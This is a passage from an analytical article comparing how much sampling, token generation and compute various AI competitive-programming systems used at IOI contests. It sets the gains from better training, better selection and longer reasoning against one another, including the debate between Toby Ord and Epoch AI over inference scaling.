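Four rounds of 200 samples and one of 1,000 make 1,800 samples per problem and 10,800 in all. At the average length on IOI 2025, that is about 0.9 billion tokens, an eighth of the 7.3 billion that GenCluster used to write its programs. But Ultra-CC activates about 11 times as many parameters per token as GenCluster's model, gpt-oss-120b, so the live run used about a third more arithmetic operations than GenCluster did to write programs, and about a third fewer than GenCluster did for writing programs and running its tournament combined.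 The team had up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips. At the measured speed, these could generate 0.9 billion tokens in half an hour, so the team probably spent most of the ten hours waiting for the longest samples in each round to finish before the next could begin.

After the contest, the researchers ran the ordinary five-round GenCorrect on the 2026 problems five times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The live score is well inside this range, so it does not clearly show that the larger last round helped. The lowest of the five runs would have placed the system just behind Xu, so outscoring the best contestant was likely but not certain.

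The run was unofficial and unsupervised by the IOI, so we have only the researchers' word that the system kept to the contest rules. They planned to release the model and code, which would let others repeat the runs, though not under live conditions. Because they tuned the system on IOI 2025, the competition version's scores on that contest are no longer an independent test. The tuning doesn't undermine the 2026 result, since the new problems were unknown at the time. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

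The 2026 problems were harder for people, whose best score fell from 591.23 in 2025 to 498.27. GenCorrect's average rose from 502 to 522, although the later runs may have used the better-trained model. A lead over the best human therefore depends partly on which problems the organisers set.

### Other AI results on the 2026 problems

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published results from the live contest, but later independent results are higher than NVIDIA's. For its *IOI* benchmark, updated on 12 October 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI gave 44 models one attempt at each problem from the last three olympiads. Each model works as an agent that can write, compile and test programs in an isolated environment. It gets the example tests but no verdicts from the grader, and only its final program counts.

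OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon earned full marks on all 18 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did so on the six from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 earned 511 points (85.17%) on the 2026 problems, also more than the best contestant. No model had multiple samples to choose from or feedback on a submission. Astra's attempts took 32 minutes and cost $6.50 on average, so one attempt at each of an olympiad's six problems costs about $39.

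Each attempt counts as one sample but may contain many drafts and tests, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of Ficek and colleagues, whose single samples were apparently generated without running any code. Outsiders also can't see whether a company's service explores several solutions in parallel before it answers.

Memorised solutions probably do not explain the best results. According to Vals AI, the contest took place after the training cutoffs of Astra and Terra. Terra also averaged only about 81% on the 2024 and 2025 problems, which it could have seen. The average across the models fell from 60.8% on the 2024 problems to 56.4% in 2025 and 52.9% in 2026. Some models may have remembered older solutions, but the fall from 2025 to 2026 could also be due to harder problems, which lowered human scores too.

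## The cases compared: better programs, better selection and more spending

GPT-6 Astra earned full marks with one attempt per problem, while AlphaCode drew up to a million samples. The table lists what developers and evaluators have published about these two systems and the main ones in between. Entries marked "calc." are calculated from published figures. All others are published unless marked "undisclosed".

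| System and contest | Samples per problem | Tokens per sample | Tokens per problem | Submissions per problem | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 41B, CodeContests | 1,000,000 | at most 768 | at most 768 million (calc.) | 10 | example tests, clustering | 34.2% of validation problems |
| AlphaCode 2, Codeforces | up to 1,000,000 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 10 | example tests, clustering, scoring model | 43% of problems |
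| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | at least 10,000 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 50 | clustering, learned scorer | 213 points |
| o3, Codeforces | 1,162 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 10 | learned scorer | 73 of 102 problems (calc.) |
| o3, IOI 2024 | 1,024 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 50 | most compute used | 395.64 points |
| OpenAI, IOI 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 50 | another model, basic heuristic | 533.29 points |
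| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1, or 9 on the hardest | experimental model | 12 of 12 problems |
| Google, ICPC 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 10 of 12 problems |
| GenCluster, IOI 2025 | 32,500 (calc.) | 37,000 (calc.) | 1.2 billion, or 2.4 billion with ranking (calc.) | 50 | clustering, tournament | 446.75 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, IOI 2025 | 500 | at most 128,000 | at most 64 million (calc.) | 50 | filters, then longest | 492 points |
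| Nano-CC, IOI 2025 | up to 1,000 (calc.) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 50 | variety, grader's scores | 468 points |
| Ultra-CC, IOI 2025 | up to 1,000 (calc.) | 89,626 | 90 million (calc.) | 50 | variety, grader's scores | 502 points |
| Ultra-CC, IOI 2026 live | 1,800 (calc.) | 84,244 | 152 million (calc.) | 50 | the same, with generated tests in the last round | 535.4 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, IOI 2024 to 2026 | 1 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1 | none | full marks |

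The two Ultra-CC lengths are averages that Ficek and colleagues measured with one sample per problem on IOI 2025. The token totals are based on the assumption that samples in the later rounds were about as long as these averages. Only five of the 14 rows have a token total, and none of the five is for an OpenAI system.

### Fewer samples, longer samples

GenCluster drew about a thirtieth as many samples per problem as AlphaCode but generated more tokens, because its average sample was nearly 50 times as long as AlphaCode's 768-token limit. AlphaCode's actual total was lower than the maximum in the table, since many of its programs must have ended before reaching that limit.

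Later systems used fewer tokens than AlphaCode, but token use fell much less than the number of samples. In 2025, Ultra-CC drew a thousandth as many samples as AlphaCode and generated about a ninth of AlphaCode's maximum number of tokens.

To compare models of different sizes, tokens can be converted into arithmetic operations (FLOP). For each token, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so

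operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

For AlphaCode's largest model this gives 2 × 41 billion × 768 million, or about 6 × 10^19 operations per problem.

| System | Tokens per problem | Active parameters | Operations per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 41B | at most 768 million | 41 billion | at most 6 × 10^19 |
| GenCluster, writing programs | 1.2 billion | about 5 billion | 1.2 × 10^19 |
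| GenCluster, with the tournament | 2.4 billion | about 5 billion | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | at most 64 million | about 37 billion | at most 5 × 10^18 |
| Ultra-CC, IOI 2025 | 90 million | 55 billion | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Ultra-CC, IOI 2026 live | 152 million | 55 billion | 1.7 × 10^19 |

AlphaCode and GenCluster used compute of the same order of magnitude. AlphaCode and DeepSeek's model differ by a factor of 2,000 in the number of samples and by a factor of about 13 in the maximum number of operations. One sample from the live version of Ultra-CC takes roughly 150 times as many operations as a full-length AlphaCode sample.

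The formula leaves out the operations that relate each new token to all the earlier ones. These add little compute for a 768-token program but a substantial amount for 80,000 tokens of reasoning, so the table understates the newer systems' compute relative to AlphaCode's. The formula also leaves out the compute used to process prompts, which contain several earlier programs in GenCorrect's later rounds, and to run programs on test inputs.

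The number of operations also doesn't determine how long a chip is busy. Li and colleagues compared their 1B model with a version that had standard attention and almost the same number of parameters. The formula gives both the same number of operations per token, but AlphaCode's design produced 4.74 samples per second on each chip and the standard one 0.37, a thirteenfold difference. The formula also doesn't account for the extra speed of Ultra-CC's live version.

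### Changing one thing at a time

Most pairs of rows in the first table differ in model, budget and selection method. A clean comparison changes only one of these, which in practice means comparing results from a single study.

**The same model with a larger budget.** AlphaCode's 41B model gained 4.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in samples, and gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster gained about 57 IOI points, or 9.5% of the maximum. Nano-CC gained about 74 points, though under perfect selection. All three cases isolate the effect of more samples. Samadi and colleagues isolated the effect of longer samples and found that gpt-oss-120b kept improving up to its highest token limit.

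AlphaCode's 1B model is the clearest case here of a better model with a similar budget, because training did not change its size or the maximum length of its programs. The five changes to fine-tuning raised its score by 5.7 percentage points with 1,000 samples and by 4.6 with a million.

Among reasoning models, the best comparison is between the two versions of Ultra-CC. Changing the teacher to GLM-5.2 added 52 points with one sample per problem, and the samples were slightly shorter. Judging by how its score rose with more samples, the earlier version would have needed about four per problem, with perfect selection, to gain as much.

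Ultra-CC also outscored GenCluster on IOI 2025, 502 to 447, with slightly fewer operations than GenCluster used just to write its programs. That comparison is harder to interpret because Ultra-CC received the grader's scores between rounds and GenCluster's model didn't.

**The same samples with better selection.** The GenCluster study found the largest clean effect. Selecting submissions by tournament scored 147 points more than choosing them at random, although the tournament doubled the number of tokens. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1-ioi scored 156 points with random submissions and that the hand-built strategy added 57. With its samples ranked, o3 solved 11 more Codeforces problems than it would have with ten random submissions.

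An older result makes selection look almost solved. Li and colleagues list results for Codex, OpenAI's programming model of 2021, on APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 coding problems. On the introductory problems, a single sample was correct 4.14% of the time. One submission chosen by filtering 1,000 samples solved 22.78%, and perfect selection would have solved 25.02%, so the filter recovered

(22.78 − 4.14) / (25.02 − 4.14) ≈ 89%

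of the possible gain. But the tests in APPS are weak. When Li and colleagues checked 50 of their own model's apparent successes on it by hand, 60% of the programs were wrong. A program that passes a few visible tests will usually pass the hidden ones too if those are also undemanding. At the IOI, where the hidden tests are thorough, o1-ioi's much more elaborate strategy recovered about 28%.

Even on APPS, filtering did not always help. AlphaCode's 1B model solved 17.67% of the introductory problems with five unfiltered samples and 14.36% with five samples filtered from 1,000.

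### Why the shares do not add up to 100%

It would be convenient to say that training brought some percentage of a system's score and sampling the rest. Nemotron-CC's small model shows why this doesn't work. These are its average scores on IOI 2025, with perfect selection in the second column:

| | 1 sample | 200 samples | Gain from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 130 | 272 | 142 |
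| After training | 291 | 461 | 170 |
| Gain from training | 161 | 189 | 331 for both together |

Training alone adds 161 points and sampling alone adds 142, for a sum of 303, or 92% of the total gain of 331. The other 28 points appear only when the two are combined. Removing training would lower the final score by 189 points, and removing sampling would lower it by 170. These losses sum to 108% of the total gain because each includes the 28 joint points. Training's share is therefore 49% if it is counted first and 57% if it is counted last. Averaging the two orders gives 53%, but the choice to average is only a convention.

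The larger Nemotron model, Ultra, shows the same pattern. Training raised its score by 31 points with one sample. With 200 samples, training raised it from below 461 to 505, a gain of more than 44 points.

Whether a better model gains more from extra samples also depends on whether you measure the gain in points or as a ratio. With 200 samples, trained Nano gained 170 points and the untrained model gained 142, but trained Nano's score grew by a factor of 1.6 and the untrained model's by 2.1. Both measures are valid, though points are the natural choice if you care about medals.

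Some improvements in training matter less as the number of samples grows. Li and colleagues pre-trained one copy of their 1B model on code and another mostly on ordinary text, then fine-tuned both in the same way. The code model led by 12.4% to 9.7% with 1,000 samples, but only by 21.5% to 21.2% with 100,000. Adding random tags and ratings to the prompt lowered the solve rate from 7.7% to 6.8% with 1,000 samples but did not lower it with 10,000 or more, presumably because variety among programs helps more in a large pool.

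Selection and sampling depend on each other even more strongly. Almost four fifths of GenCluster's 147-point lead over random submissions required both the larger pool and the tournament, because the solve rate is coverage multiplied by the chance of picking a correct program. If both double, the solve rate quadruples, for example from 10% to 40%, a gain of 30 percentage points. Doubling only one would add 10 percentage points.

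### Is longer reasoning a better program or more spending?

A model that succeeds more often because it reasons for 80,000 tokens instead of 8,000 writes better programs, but it also uses ten times as many tokens.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the gain from reinforcement learning has come from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model he assumes it started from, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it generated and drew a trend line. The base model's score fell slightly below the line. He attributes that gap to training and the rise along the line to longer reasoning.

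If B(t) is the base model's score with t tokens, R(t) is the reasoning model's, and T is the longer length, Ord's split is

R(T) − B(t) = [R(t) − B(t)] + [R(T) − R(t)]

On the hardest problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, longer reasoning accounted for 28 of the 34 percentage points gained, or 82%, but used up to 30 times as many tokens. It accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 92% on a mock version of the AIME exam.

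Like the shares for Nemotron-CC, these percentages depend on the order of counting. Ord counts training first, at the short length. Counting length first requires B(T), the score the base model would get if it wrote 30 times as much. If the base model could make no use of the extra tokens, B(T) would equal B(t), and this order would attribute all 34 points to training. Ord acknowledges that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long reasoning productively. His percentages are better read as a statement about running costs, because in either order, most of the improvement requires paying for the longer reasoning every time the model is used.

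Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier run the reasoning model with its thinking turned off and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to extra compute. Ord objects that the model still wrote about twice as much as the base model with thinking off, so the half attributed to training includes some gain from extra compute.

None of Ord's benchmarks is a programming contest. Nobody can repeat his calculation for Nano-CC, because Ficek and colleagues don't report Nano's sample lengths before or after training. His analysis covers only the first step from a base model to a reasoning model. Sample length explains less of the difference in scores between reasoning models. For example, GLM-5.2 outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash with shorter samples.

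Published scaling curves don't separate these causes either. OpenAI announced o1 with a chart showing accuracy rising almost linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. AlphaCode's solve rate rises in much the same way with the number of independent samples. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a chart like o1's can hardly distinguish its reasoning from brute-force sampling. The essay guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the published data don't show by how much.

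Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* instead proposes counting a gain as inference scaling only if the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost, since harder tasks take people longer too. An IOI contestant has an average of 100 minutes per problem. Astra's attempts cost $6.50 each, equivalent to paying that contestant $3.90 an hour, so by this definition its long reasoning hardly counts as extra spending. GenCluster's 2.4 billion tokens, by contrast, would cost about $240 per problem even at a hypothetical ten cents per million.

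### How long the extra cost lasts

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025), compares the returns from compute used for reinforcement learning and compute used when the model is run. OpenAI's o1 announcement charted accuracy on the AIME exam against each, over about a hundredfold increase. More compute at the time of use raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that the slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so matching a hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

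The factor depends heavily on how one reads the charts. The rounded figures, taken literally, give 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training, so a 60-point gain would take 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much training. Ord found rough support for his figure in o3's training curve, which rises from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

The poor returns from reinforcement learning mattered little while it used a small share of training compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training, and brings the same benefit as tripling the tokens in every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point and that further progress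 would depend mainly on longer reasoning, which takes more compute every time a model is used. Scores from single attempts at contest problems have kept rising since then, but without token counts from OpenAI and Google it is unclear whether this contradicts him.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, agrees in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that users must pay for those outputs. It disputes that this cost burden will last. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models reason more concisely, and both software and chips improve.

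Its example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months. That rate equals a factor of 5.2 per year, at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

Epoch AI also considers the data behind the factor of 10,000 too limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, the slopes are based on a few points, and better training algorithms can more than double the slope. Epoch AI adds in a footnote that Ord's estimates mostly ignore other ways of using compute when a model runs, such as drawing many samples and keeping the best, the method contest systems have relied on most.

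Contest results fit Epoch AI's description of falling costs. GLM-5.2's single samples for the six problems of IOI 2025 take about 516,000 tokens. On GenCluster's curve, gpt-oss-120b needs roughly 950 million tokens before ranking to match their score, so the number of tokens fell by a factor of about 1,800 within a year. The reduction in operations is smaller if GLM-5.2 activates more parameters than gpt-oss-120b. GLM-5.2's developers may also have trained it on the published solutions. Epoch AI has a similar worry about its own trend, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

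The two positions are largely compatible. Ord describes the cost of reaching the best score available at a given time, which is what someone who wants to win this year's olympiad has to pay. Epoch AI describes how fast the cost of reaching that same score falls afterwards.

### Costs outside the per-problem budget

If training costs C operations and each problem then takes S, the average cost over n problems is

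S + C / n

A company that answers millions of questions can almost ignore C / n, but a team that trains a model for one olympiad divides C by only six.

AlphaCode used more compute for training than for sampling. Pre-training the 41B model took 205,000 steps with 2,048 examples each, or about 420 million examples, each as long as a problem statement plus a full-length program. Training on a text takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so pre-training used about as much compute as generating 1.26 billion samples. That would be enough for a million samples on each of 1,260 problems, while the validation set had 117 problems.

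Reasoning models also require compute for a teacher model, which writes their training examples. If the 1.2 million examples that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for Nano-CC were half as long as its answers on IOI 2025, they came to 72 billion tokens, about ten times what GenCluster used to write all its programs. Training Nano on them three times would then have taken about 4 × 10^21 operations, as many as GenCluster would need to write programs for more than 50 olympiads. Nano-CC's budget per problem excludes all of this compute, as well as the compute used to train the teacher.

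The starting models also built on a good deal of earlier work. Ficek and colleagues began Ultra-CC from a version of Ultra that NVIDIA had already trained with reinforcement learning to serve as a teacher for its general-purpose model. The 31 points they report for training Ultra-CC therefore exclude the gains from that earlier training. They also ran gpt-oss-120b on the training problems to find faulty tests and statements, and no per-problem budget includes that compute either.

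Contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test problems or their solutions during training, distorts the comparison in a different way. A model that remembers a solution gets it right in a single sample with very little compute, so it seems better at writing programs. Extra samples and selection then have less to add, which makes better programs appear to account for an even larger share of the gain.

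Removing the test problems from one's own data, as Ficek and colleagues did, doesn't fully prevent this. If the developers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash had trained it on published solutions to the IOI 2025 problems, it could have passed on the methods from those solutions through the examples it wrote for similar problems. The live run at IOI 2026 avoided this difficulty, but there are no comparable scores for 2026 with and without training, so the cleanest measurement of how training and sampling combine still comes from a contest whose solutions were already online.
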